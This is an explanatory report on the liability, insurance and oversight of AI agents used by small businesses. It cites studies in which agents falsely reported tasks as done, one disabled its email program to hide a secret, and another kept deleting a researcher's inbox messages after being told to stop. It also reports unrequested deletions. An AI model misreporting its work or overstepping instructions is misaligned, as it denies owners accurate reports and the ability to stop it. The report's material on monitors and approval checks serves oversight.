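The agent's autonomy is unlikely to protect the companies behind it from liability. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the taskforce compares autonomous AI to a child, whose actions usually do not break the link between an adult's carelessness and the harm. But Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes an exception for harm that nobody could have foreseen, and the taskforce accepts that the law may need to develop to deal with very autonomous agents.

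The business's own carelessness can reduce its compensation. This is more likely in commercial cases, for example if the business ignored the vendor's warnings or did not step in when the first errors appeared. Unlike in Texas or Maryland, there is no fixed percentage of fault at which the business loses all compensation.

### Liability to customers and the vendor's terms

An employer is vicariously liable for many wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The taskforce concludes that this rule does not apply to an AI agent, because the agent is not a person and cannot commit a wrong. A customer who sues a shop in negligence over its agent therefore has to show that the shop or someone working for it was careless, for instance in choosing or supervising the agent. The shop may still be liable under its contracts with customers even if no one was careless.

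Some organizations also owe a duty that they cannot pass on. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), of the law firm Shoosmiths, mention care homes and schools as places where such duties may arise. If a small care home owes this duty and a faulty AI tool leads it to give a resident the wrong medicine, the home could be liable even if it chose and checked the tool carefully. The home could ask a court to make the developer contribute, but their contract might limit or rule out that claim.

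A&O Shearman calls businesses in this position the "squeezed middle". Its example is an application developer that is liable to its customers but cannot pass the cost on to its suppliers. A small business that deploys an agent, like the wedding venue in the earlier example, can have the same problem.

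## Insurance for losses caused by agents

A small business that cannot pass a loss on to the vendor may be able to claim on its insurance. But insurers designed most ordinary business policies to cover accidents, hacking and theft, and a mistake by an AI agent using a valid login often fits none of these.

### Three mistakes under four ordinary policies

General liability insurance covers outsiders' claims for injury, property damage and certain wrongs in advertising. American businesses often buy it together with property insurance in a package called a businessowners policy. Firms that sell advice or services may add professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that they did their work carelessly. Cyber insurance mainly covers security breaches, and crime insurance covers theft and fraud. The table shows the likely result under typical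 wording, though policies vary a good deal.

| Policy | Agent deletes the business's records | Agent pays the wrong party | Agent makes a false promise to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | No: the loss is the business's own | No: the loss is the business's own | No: the customer loses only money |
| Professional liability | Only claims by clients who suffer as a result | Only if a client claims the money | Possibly, if the promise was part of a professional service |
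| Cyber | Possibly, if the policy covers accidental system failures | Usually only after fraud | Usually not |
| Crime | No | Only after theft or fraud | No |

A cyber policy is the business's best chance of coverage for deleted records. Most of these policies require a security breach, and an insurer can argue that a deletion by the business's own agent is not one. Some also cover accidental system failures, and may then pay for restoring data and for income lost after a waiting period of several hours. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says, for example, that cyber or property insurance might cover a logistics platform failure that disrupts a supply chain. A standard businessowners policy offers much less, typically $10,000 a year for restoring data, and only after causes such as a fire or a virus.

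A mistaken payment is harder to claim for because crime insurance covers only losses caused by a crime. In *Pestmaster Services v. Travelers* (2016), a pest control company had authorized a payroll contractor to withdraw money from its account, and the contractor spent some of it on its own expenses. A federal appeals court held that the company's computer fraud insurance covered only unauthorized transfers. A business that gives its agent the bank login has the same problem because it has authorized the agent to make transfers, and its claim is weaker than Pestmaster's because a mistaken payment isn't fraud.

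Insurers sell separate cover for money that a business is tricked into sending to fraudsters. In 2020 the cyber insurer Cowbell offered small firms up to $250,000 of this cover, with a deductible (the part of each loss that the customer pays) of at least $10,000, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Such cover often pays only if the fraudster deceived an employee, so an insurer might refuse to pay if the fraudster deceived an AI agent. It would not cover the earlier example of an agent that typed $48,000 instead of $4,800.

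When an agent makes a false promise, the customer usually loses only money, and general liability insurance does not cover purely financial losses. The standard form also excludes claims over prices wrongly described in advertising. Professional liability insurance might help an accountant whose agent gives a client bad tax advice, but a furniture shop rarely has it. These policies also commonly exclude obligations a business takes on by contract, so an insurer could refuse to cover the $9,000 the shop lost on its $25 chairs.

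PocketOS has not said what insurance it had. As a software company, it could have bought technology professional liability insurance, which Fenwick, another law firm, says could cover liability for software errors. Such a policy might have covered claims by the car rental firms. But liability policies usually do not reimburse voluntary work done without the insurer's consent, such as the founder's help with rebuilding bookings.

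### The generative AI exclusions

Many older policies do not mention AI, so whether they cover losses caused by it depends on how a court reads their general terms. Insurers call this "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that it leads to disputes and prevents insurers from seeing how much AI risk they have taken on. Insurers have mainly responded by excluding that risk.

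The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many American insurers use. It issued three optional exclusions for general liability insurance with a January 2026 edition date:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, such as defamation or copying a rival's advertisement.
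- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies for products and finished work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. The definition, reproduced in PropertyCasualty360 (2025), covers a machine-based system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". Because it describes the system and not the particular output that caused the harm, an agent built on a language model fits even if it caused the harm through an action, such as switching off a freezer.

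The words "arising out of" are broad too. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI was only one factor in a loss. For example, it might apply to a loss on a job where the builder used AI only for one estimate. No leading court case has yet tested the wording, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

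The exclusions make little difference to coverage for the three mistakes in the table, because general liability insurance rarely covered them anyway. They matter more for rare physical accidents. Suppose a property manager's agent marks a tenant's report of a gas leak as resolved, and the tenant is badly hurt. General liability insurance would normally pay for a lawyer and for damages up to the policy's limit. If CG 40 47 were attached to the policy, the insurer could refuse to pay for either, and the claim could bankrupt the firm.

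### How many insurers use them

Insurers have filed the exclusions with state regulators in large numbers. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 records in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 (58%) were in force. All but 123 concerned types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

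These are state-level records, so an insurer that files the same form in many states probably appears many times. They do not show how many policies contain an exclusion. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents, explains that insurers often file a form to have the option of using it, then apply it only to some customers. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

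Seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings from January to 21 April 2026, according to data Big “I” cites from the research company Insuraviews. Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which add cover above a basic policy's limit. Many small firms do not have these policies.

Regulators have seldom objected. Insuraviews found that they had approved just over 41% of filings and rejected fewer than 1%, which suggests that many were still pending. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports an approval rate of more than 80%, but only for requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

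Lam argues that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. This argument has some merit, since a shop is better off with general liability insurance that excludes AI than with none. But the shop has to notice the exclusion, which may be a single page added to a renewal document.

A separate exclusion from the insurer Berkley could limit coverage for agent losses even more. It applies to professional liability and two kinds of management liability insurance, and Jones Day quotes a definition of AI that includes any machine-based system that infers how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. An accountant whose professional liability policy has this exclusion could lose coverage under the one ordinary policy that might have covered an agent's bad advice.

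### Policies written for AI agents

The policy that best fits a small business's agent, Cowbell's AI liability policy, will not be available until 1 January 2027. Cowbell announced it in November for small and medium-sized American businesses that deploy agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it covers both the business's own losses and claims by others after an "AI Incident", which includes an AI tool exceeding its authorized scope, acting without required approval or producing inaccurate output. The business does not have to show that anyone hacked it or committed a crime.

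Two of these conditions depend on rules that the business has set. For example, an agent can act without "required approval" only if the owner required approval for that action. A shop that lets its agent pay every invoice automatically might therefore have a weaker claim than one whose agent ignores a rule requiring approval above $1,000. If the agent paid the wrong amount, the first shop could still argue that the error was inaccurate output, but Cowbell says its cover for lost funds applies to manipulation, unapproved actions and control failures.

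It is also unclear how far the policy covers false promises. Cowbell's list of third-party claims includes discrimination, infringement, injury and property damage, but not a customer's purely financial loss. Yet *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of Cowbell's examples, in which a bookkeeping agent files tax returns using outdated rates and the clients sue over their penalties. A buyer should ask to see the full policy wording before relying on the list or the example.

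Cowbell has not published limits or prices. It will consider how well a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and which controls apply. It will sell the policy through wholesale brokers on a "non-admitted" basis. This generally means that state regulators have not approved the wording or price and that no state guarantee fund pays claims if the insurer fails.

HSB, part of the reinsurance group Munich Re, introduced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses* reports that other insurers would add the cover to their policies once regulators approved it, so a shop can have it only if its insurer takes part. The cover applies to injury, property damage and advertising injury. It replaces much of what CG 40 47 removes, and would help the property manager but not a business whose agent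 paid the wrong supplier.

Other companies offer or plan broader cover:

- Testudo designed a policy for businesses that deploy other companies' AI, and excluded AI vendors. It covers financial loss that AI errors cause to third parties and does not require lengthy audits, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.
- AIUC combines insurance with a safety standard and independent audits that try to make an agent fail. It planned to cover both vendors and their customers, with lower prices for safer agents, as Fortune (2025) reported.
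- Klaimee offers cover that companies deploying agents can buy online without a broker, according to its own description on Y Combinator's *Klaimee* page.
- Harbor, which raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)).

PYMNTS reports that standalone AI policies in general have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Even the cheapest policy could cost as much as the shop's $480-a-year agent. Insurance may still be worthwhile for a business whose agent can access its bank account, but less so for one that uses an agent to draft newsletters.

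Few businesses seem to have bought such policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies had not. There is no public record of an insurer paying a claim under such a policy for an agent's mistake, so nobody outside the industry can yet judge how insurers will interpret the wording.

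### Setting a price without past claims

Car insurers can set prices using data from millions of past accidents. There is no comparable record for AI agents, partly because businesses have little reason to publicize the agents' mistakes. Past claims would also go out of date quickly, because a vendor can replace the model in the middle of a one-year policy.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose using the agent's activity log instead. The log records every command the agent sends and every tool it uses. They price each job separately, because the same agent can be harmless in a test system but cause very expensive losses in a company's accounts.

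The method sorts the actions in a log into types, such as reading, writing or deleting. It scores each action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the job it comes and how clearly the agent caused the result. It multiplies the other scores by the reversibility score, so an action that only reads data, which leaves nothing to reverse, adds no risk. The job's total combines the average score of its actions with the scores of the riskiest ones.

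The total gives the chance of a loss, and the customer's circumstances give its likely size. The expected claim is then:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − r) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

The expected claim is the chance of a loss, multiplied by a score for how clearly the log ties the loss to the agent, and by the insurer's share of the loss above the deductible, up to the policy limit. Suppose a job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the shop's $60,000 loss, and the log scores 0.9. If the deductible is $10,000, the limit is $100,000 and the customer keeps 10% of the loss above the deductible, the expected claim is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $40.50. To set the premium, the insurer adds a margin and a surcharge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

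Because no closed claims for AI agents existed, Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 jobs for four kinds of customer and also used 1,000 real logs from coding agents. They based the size of losses on 31 public cases. In the simulation, a flat price per product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job, compared with $569 for prices based on logs.

The improvement is partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers' own rules also determined what each simulated job should cost. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 of these labels unchanged, which shows that the rules are reasonable but not that the dollar amounts are right. The risk score predicts failure only modestly. On 5,000 real coding logs, it ranked a failed job as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers present their results as a comparison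 of pricing methods, not as rates an insurer could charge.

Accurate prices do not prevent losses. When the researchers used the scores to choose which of the 1,000 real coding jobs to stop or review, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. Using the scores gave the same protection as a panel of AI reviewers, but required reviewing 18.8% of jobs instead of 51.3%. An insurer might therefore reduce claims more by requiring checks on a few risky actions than by refining its prices.

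The method works only for agents with a narrow role and limited permissions, because the logs of other agents vary too much to compare. A bookkeeping agent that can prepare but not send payments might qualify. An all-purpose assistant connected to the shop's email, bank and website would not, although an owner might most want insurance for that kind of agent. The shop would also need access to detailed logs, which the vendor may hold.

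In the simulation, charging everyone the same price led low-risk customers to overpay and leave, which raised the price for those who remained. For example, a café whose agent only answers questions about opening hours will not keep paying toward the losses of firms whose agents move money.

### One update, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If one shop in 1,000 loses $60,000 each year, as in the earlier example, an insurer that covers 10,000 shops can expect about 10 claims a year, at a cost of $60 per shop. Some years will be worse, but 30 claims would be very unusual.

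If many of the shops use the same model, however, one faulty update could harm them all at once. The CrowdStrike update that grounded Delta's flights shows how quickly a fault can spread. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a faulty update costs 2,000 of these shops $60,000 each.

| | Ordinary year | Year with the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99% | 1% |
| Claims | About 10 | 2,000 |
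| Total cost | $600,000 | $120 million |
| Cost per shop | $60 | $12,000 |

The average cost per shop rises from $60 to about $179 a year. At that premium, which still looks affordable for a shop, the insurer collects only $1.8 million a year and would need about 67 years of premiums to pay for one bad update.

Signing up more shops does not solve this. If q is the chance of a bad year, then according to a formula in the paper by Xu and colleagues, the variance of the average claim approaches q(1 − q) times the square of the difference between the average claims in bad and ordinary years as the number of customers grows. In this example, the typical swing (the standard deviation) stays at nearly $1,200 per shop however many shops the insurer covers.

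Because one update to an AI agent can harm many customers at once, the insurer needs more capital, reinsurance or a limit on what it pays for a single event. In one simulation, a heavy surcharge for extreme losses raised the insurer's rate of solvency (premiums covering claims and costs) from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the cover. Some cyber insurers already set a separate limit for such events. A shop that buys $100,000 of AI cover should check for this limit, because it could receive much less if the same update also harmed thousands of others.

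### When the insurer pursues the vendor

An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, which is called subrogation. But the insurer gets only the rights the customer had, so it is bound by the same liability cap, exclusions and arbitration clause as the customer.

Suppose the shop loses $60,000, its insurance covers all but a $10,000 deductible, and the vendor's terms cap liability at $240. Many US states let the customer recover its uninsured loss before the insurer takes any of the vendor's payment, although a policy can sometimes change this. Under that rule, the shop would keep the $240.

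| Who bears the loss | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | $59,760 | $9,760, plus premiums |
| Insurer | Nothing | $50,000 |
| Vendor | $240 | $240 |

The vendor pays the same amount either way. The insurer has to recover its $50,000 from the premiums of other businesses that deploy agents.

An insurer is better placed than a shop to challenge the cap, for example by alleging gross negligence, because it has lawyers and can reuse technical evidence if one fault has harmed many of its customers. But under terms like Anthropic's, it would still have to arbitrate each customer's claim separately. An arbitration costs about $46,000 on the earlier estimate, so a single $50,000 claim would hardly be worth pursuing even if the insurer were certain to win.

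The vendor's own liability insurance does not raise the cap either. It normally pays only what the vendor legally owes, and a vendor with a $240 cap owes the shop at most $240, even if it has $10 million of cover. A policy that covers the vendor's customers directly, as AIUC planned, would be more useful to the shop.

A business normally keeps its insurance cover if it accepted a vendor's liability cap before a loss, but it can lose that cover by giving up rights against the vendor afterwards. If the shop accepts a free year's subscription from the vendor in return for dropping all claims, without asking its insurer first, the insurer may refuse to pay the $50,000.

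Subrogation can also work against the small business. If a car rental firm's insurer had paid for the weekend's lost bookings, it could have tried to recover the money from PocketOS. Only PocketOS's own contract with the rental firm, not Cursor's or Railway's terms, could have limited that claim.

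## Whether a small business can supervise, stop or undo an agent

Vendors, insurers and courts often assume that someone at the business is watching the agent. OpenAI's terms require it, the insurer Cowbell plans to consider how well customers monitor their AI tools, and an English court could reduce the compensation of a business that did not step in after the first errors. To supervise the agent, a person has to see what it does, understand it, have time to react and be able to stop it.

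### Seeing, understanding and having time

According to the US Census Bureau, nearly nine in ten American firms with employees have fewer than 20. NFIB, a small-business association, found in 2025 that about a quarter of small employers used AI. A firm with fewer than 20 employees often has no engineer, so the person overseeing an agent is likely to be the owner or an office manager with other work to do.

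The owner needs a record from a source other than the agent to see what the agent does. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts and could run commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when it had not. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the information was gone.

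A bank statement or a connected service's log is better evidence, but somebody has to read it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and even among these professionals, only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agents did.

The evidence on understanding is more encouraging. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to code. People outside software had a verified success in about 26% of sessions, compared with 30% for people in software jobs.

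But people made only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A café owner can decide to remove duplicate entries from the customer list, while the agent chooses the command that removes them. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written about 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A bookkeeper who is an expert on invoices may still be a novice on databases. Anthropic had its model judge success from transcripts, so these figures do not show whether the agent damaged something that nobody mentioned.

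People can also check an agent's work and still miss a mistake. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected results but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. Similarly, an owner who checks only that a month's invoices add up will not discover that one payment went to the wrong supplier.

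Time is the hardest of these to find. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and the owner spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the review takes 100 minutes. At $30 an hour, a day's review would cost $50, more than a $40 monthly subscription. If the owner reviews actions only afterwards, the damage may already be done, since a deletion like the one at PocketOS can take nine seconds.

### How people respond to approval prompts

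An approval prompt makes the agent wait, which can give the owner time to think, but people approve almost everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. They are not necessarily careless, because most commands are routine and safe. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

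Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company then gave the same commands to its automated check, a classifier that looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's figures imply the following split:

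| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The check alone caught 937 commands (89%). Adding the testers' judgment would have caught only six more.

People may be more careful with their own data than with a test project, but professional testers should be better than a shop owner at recognizing a dangerous command. Anthropic benefits commercially if customers accept fewer interruptions, but it designed the experiment sensibly, and the gap is too large to dismiss. It is less clear how far the result applies to other kinds of agent, because their mistakes may be harder to spot than a command that deletes a database. For example, a payment to the wrong supplier may look exactly like a payment to the right one.

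In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other apps. At first it left the check optional for Enterprise customers, to give their administrators time to consider the change. Small firms on the Team plan that had never chosen a setting got a notice in the product. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

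Supervision habits also change over months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from before the default changed. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

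Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps proceed without intervening. This works when a person can correct the result later, as with a badly written report, but it does little against a consequential action that finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

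*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment with 113 participants who, like most small business owners, did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

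| How participants supervised the agent | Unrequested actions they approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked in total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 40% | 60% |
| Decided only on actions that a model had flagged | 46% | 54% |
| Set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 67% | 40% |

In the second group, the automated review flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants then approved nearly half of them. In the third group, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The 16 "never" rules stopped every unrequested action they covered. Participants in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

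No real money or data was at stake, and some unrequested actions looked helpful. Yan also assigned some people to the third group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable. The high approval rate in every group is harder to attribute to these limitations. Among people who decided on every action, 35% let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

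These results fit older research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have observed it in aviation and medical diagnosis, and its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Knowing about the danger does not seem to be enough to make people supervise agents closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who reviewed the agent's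 code carefully were not significantly more careful about its actions.

Poor approval prompts add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not explain what would happen to the files. For example, an owner might have to approve a script without seeing what it contains, and even careful reading of the prompt would not allow an informed decision.

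*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who only oversee an agent gradually lose the skills they need to catch its rare mistakes. An office manager who has not reconciled the accounts for a year, for example, may no longer notice an odd entry. The claim is more an argument than a measured result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, as do the testers' and Yan's simulated day. But ordinary work has distractions that a ten-minute experiment lacks, so there is little reason to expect owners to do better.

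### Controls and logs in two products

QuickBooks Online and ChatGPT Business are both aimed at smaller firms. The table compares what Intuit tells customers about controls in its *Overview of agents in QuickBooks Online* with what OpenAI tells them in its Service Terms.

| | QuickBooks Online | ChatGPT Business |
|---|---|---|
| Example of an action | Updates bank transactions automatically | Requests a reservation through a connected app |
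| General control | Agents act "with your permission" | Administrators can suspend a user's access |
| Switching off one function | Overview describes no off switch | Customer can control whether an app is enabled |
| Record of actions | Overview describes no log | Terms mention access to logs only for Enterprise administrators |

Intuit tells owners that they are "always in control". Its Accounting Agent asks questions about unclear bank transactions, handles messages between the owner and the accountant, and then updates the transactions. If the owner has approved all such updates in advance, they learn of a mistake only by looking for it. QuickBooks also has an audit log of changes to the books, which could help, but it is unclear from the overview whether the log separates the agent's changes from a person's.

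In its terms, OpenAI requires every customer, regardless of size, to review an agent's actions and communications, but it promises logging only to the customers most likely to have an IT department. A small firm may still be able to do this review from its own conversation history, and the product may offer more than the terms mention.

### Five ways to stop an agent

In a two-person firm, the owner doesn't need anyone's permission to stop an agent, but finding the right switch is difficult. The table shows what each switch usually does, though products differ.

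| Step | Who holds the switch | How fast it works | What may continue | What the business loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the run | The person using the agent | Usually seconds | Commands already sent; scheduled runs | The unfinished task |
| Disable the feature | The workspace administrator | Usually minutes | Other features; payments already in a queue | That automated service |
| Revoke credentials | The account holder at the connected service | From seconds to about an hour | Access through any other password or token | Every program that uses the same credential |
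| Disconnect the account | The administrator at the vendor or the connected service | Usually minutes | Use of data the vendor has already copied | Automatic updates, such as a bank feed |
| End the subscription | The person who manages billing | Often only at the end of the paid period | Tokens the business created elsewhere | The agent and perhaps its history |

Cancelling a run with a stop button that ends the program does not depend on the agent following instructions, unlike telling the agent to stop. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued after being told to stop.

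Cancelling one run may not prevent the next. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested ran on software that, by default, woke them every 30 minutes to check for tasks, and it could also start separate jobs at set times. An agent could therefore become active again after the owner closes the conversation. Turning off the wake-ups prevents this if the same setting also covers scheduled jobs.

Interrupting a task can itself cause a loss. Suppose an agent has paid six of a firm's twelve employees when the owner cancels the run. The other six are still waiting for their wages, and restarting the task from the beginning could pay the first six twice. Before paying the rest, the owner has to compare the bank's list of payments with the payroll.

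Revoking credentials at the connected service is the most reliable step in an emergency because it does not depend on the vendor. At PocketOS, switching off Cursor would have stopped the agent but not anyone or anything else that found the same token. Revocation is not always instant, because some services issue temporary access tokens that keep working until they expire, often after about an hour.

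To stop an agent by revoking its credentials, the owner has to know which credentials exist and who controls them. In a small firm, the web designer may hold the administrator's login, or several programs may share one token. Revoking that token would stop the agent, but it could also stop the online checkout. Giving each agent a separate login avoids this.

Canceling the subscription is the slowest way to stop an agent and a poor one in an emergency. Many online services stay active until the end of the paid month, so the agent may keep running. The customer could also lose access to the logs it needs for an insurance claim or a complaint to the vendor.

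All five steps depend on someone noticing the problem. If an agent starts offering $250 chairs for $25 at nine in the evening and the owner looks at the orders at eight the next morning, the agent will have offered the wrong price for eleven hours before the owner stops it, however fast the stop button works.

### Reversing what the agent did

Some actions cannot be reversed. Vanlightly's example in *Remediation* is an email that the wrong person has already read. Other actions can be reversed, but only if the business or its suppliers prepared a way to do so beforehand.

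| Safeguard | What it can prevent or reverse | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | A deletion that someone notices during the waiting period | Records that the agent overwrites instead of deleting |
| Payment hold | A payment that the bank has not yet sent | A mistake that nobody notices before the bank releases the money |
| Drafts | A message or order that a person has not yet sent | Errors that the person overlooks |
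| Spending limit | Payments above a set amount | Smaller payments to the wrong supplier |
| Independent backup | Loss or corruption of records | Work since the last copy; leaked data; money already paid |

Delayed deletion is valuable because it works even if nobody is watching when the mistake happens. Railway's 48-hour delay gives customers time to notice that a volume has disappeared. But it would not have helped the Canadian franchise that lost the contents of its database while the volume stayed in place.

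An owner could similarly ask the bank to hold large payments until the next day or until a second person has approved them. If a payment has already gone out through the ACH network, which US businesses use for payroll and many invoices, the sender's bank can request a reversal within five banking days if the amount or recipient was wrong, but the recipient may have spent the money by then. A wire transfer is usually final once the recipient's bank has accepted it.

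Owners can approve drafts carelessly too, but the problem is milder. An owner who reviews ten proposed payments together at the end of the day is interrupted less than one who answers 200 prompts, and can compare the list with the invoices. There is much less time to catch a mistaken email. Gmail lets a user take back a message for at most 30 seconds after it is sent, which is little use if an agent sends it while the owner is serving a customer.

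Spending limits work best when the bank or card company enforces them. With a $5,000 limit per payment, the bank would have refused the $48,000 payment that the agent in the earlier example sent instead of $4,800. Telling the agent not to spend more than $5,000 is much weaker, because it can misread or ignore the instruction. The business also needs a daily limit, since ten payments of $4,800 add up to $48,000.

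Independent backups protect against the largest data losses. A copy is independent only if the agent cannot reach it with any login or token it might find, and ideally a different company stores it. The business also has to test that it can restore the copy.

### The Swedish television programme

In October 2026, an AI agent appears to have caused a much larger loss of this kind. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relays a report by the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, in which unnamed sources claimed that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The programme was due to start on 22 November.

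The broadcaster, TV4, denied that an agent was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the series again, but the premiere moved to 2027. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but a named executive backed its account. The claim that an agent was involved rests on anonymous sources, so the case is poor evidence about AI agents.

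The example does show how much recovery depends on what else survives. The producers lost weeks of editing when the backup failed, and they could have lost the season if the raw footage had gone too. A small business often has an equivalent of raw footage, such as order emails, bank records or paper receipts. PocketOS rebuilt bookings from this kind of material. Rebuilding records this way is slow and expensive, but it is possible because the agent never had access to all the copies.

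People without technical staff can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude also deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes. Someone who asks for new page numbers has little reason to prepare for a deletion, so a nightly backup is safer than one made only before risky tasks.

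### The EU's legal duty to oversee

The EU's AI Act requires deployers to oversee an AI system only when it is high-risk. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, judging whether a person should get credit, and assigning work to employees based on their behaviour or personal traits. Paying invoices, taking bookings and answering questions about refunds are not normally high-risk.

Therefore, the high-risk rules generally apply to a café with 12 staff if it uses an agent to rank applicants for a waiter's job, but not if it uses one to take table reservations. The Act has no exemption for small deployers.

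Under Article 26, the café would have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the system seemed to present a serious enough risk, the café would have to suspend it and inform the vendor. It would also have to keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. A café that cannot obtain the logs does not break this last rule, but it has less evidence if a rejected applicant complains.

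The vendor has matching duties under Article 14, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that a person can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. This divides the work more realistically than a contract that only tells the customer to provide appropriate oversight. But awareness of automation bias won't help much if, as the survey of developers suggests, knowing about the risks does little to change how people approve actions.

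These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and toys that already have to meet EU safety rules. From those dates, a deployer that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a café with a turnover of €600,000 could be fined at most €18,000.

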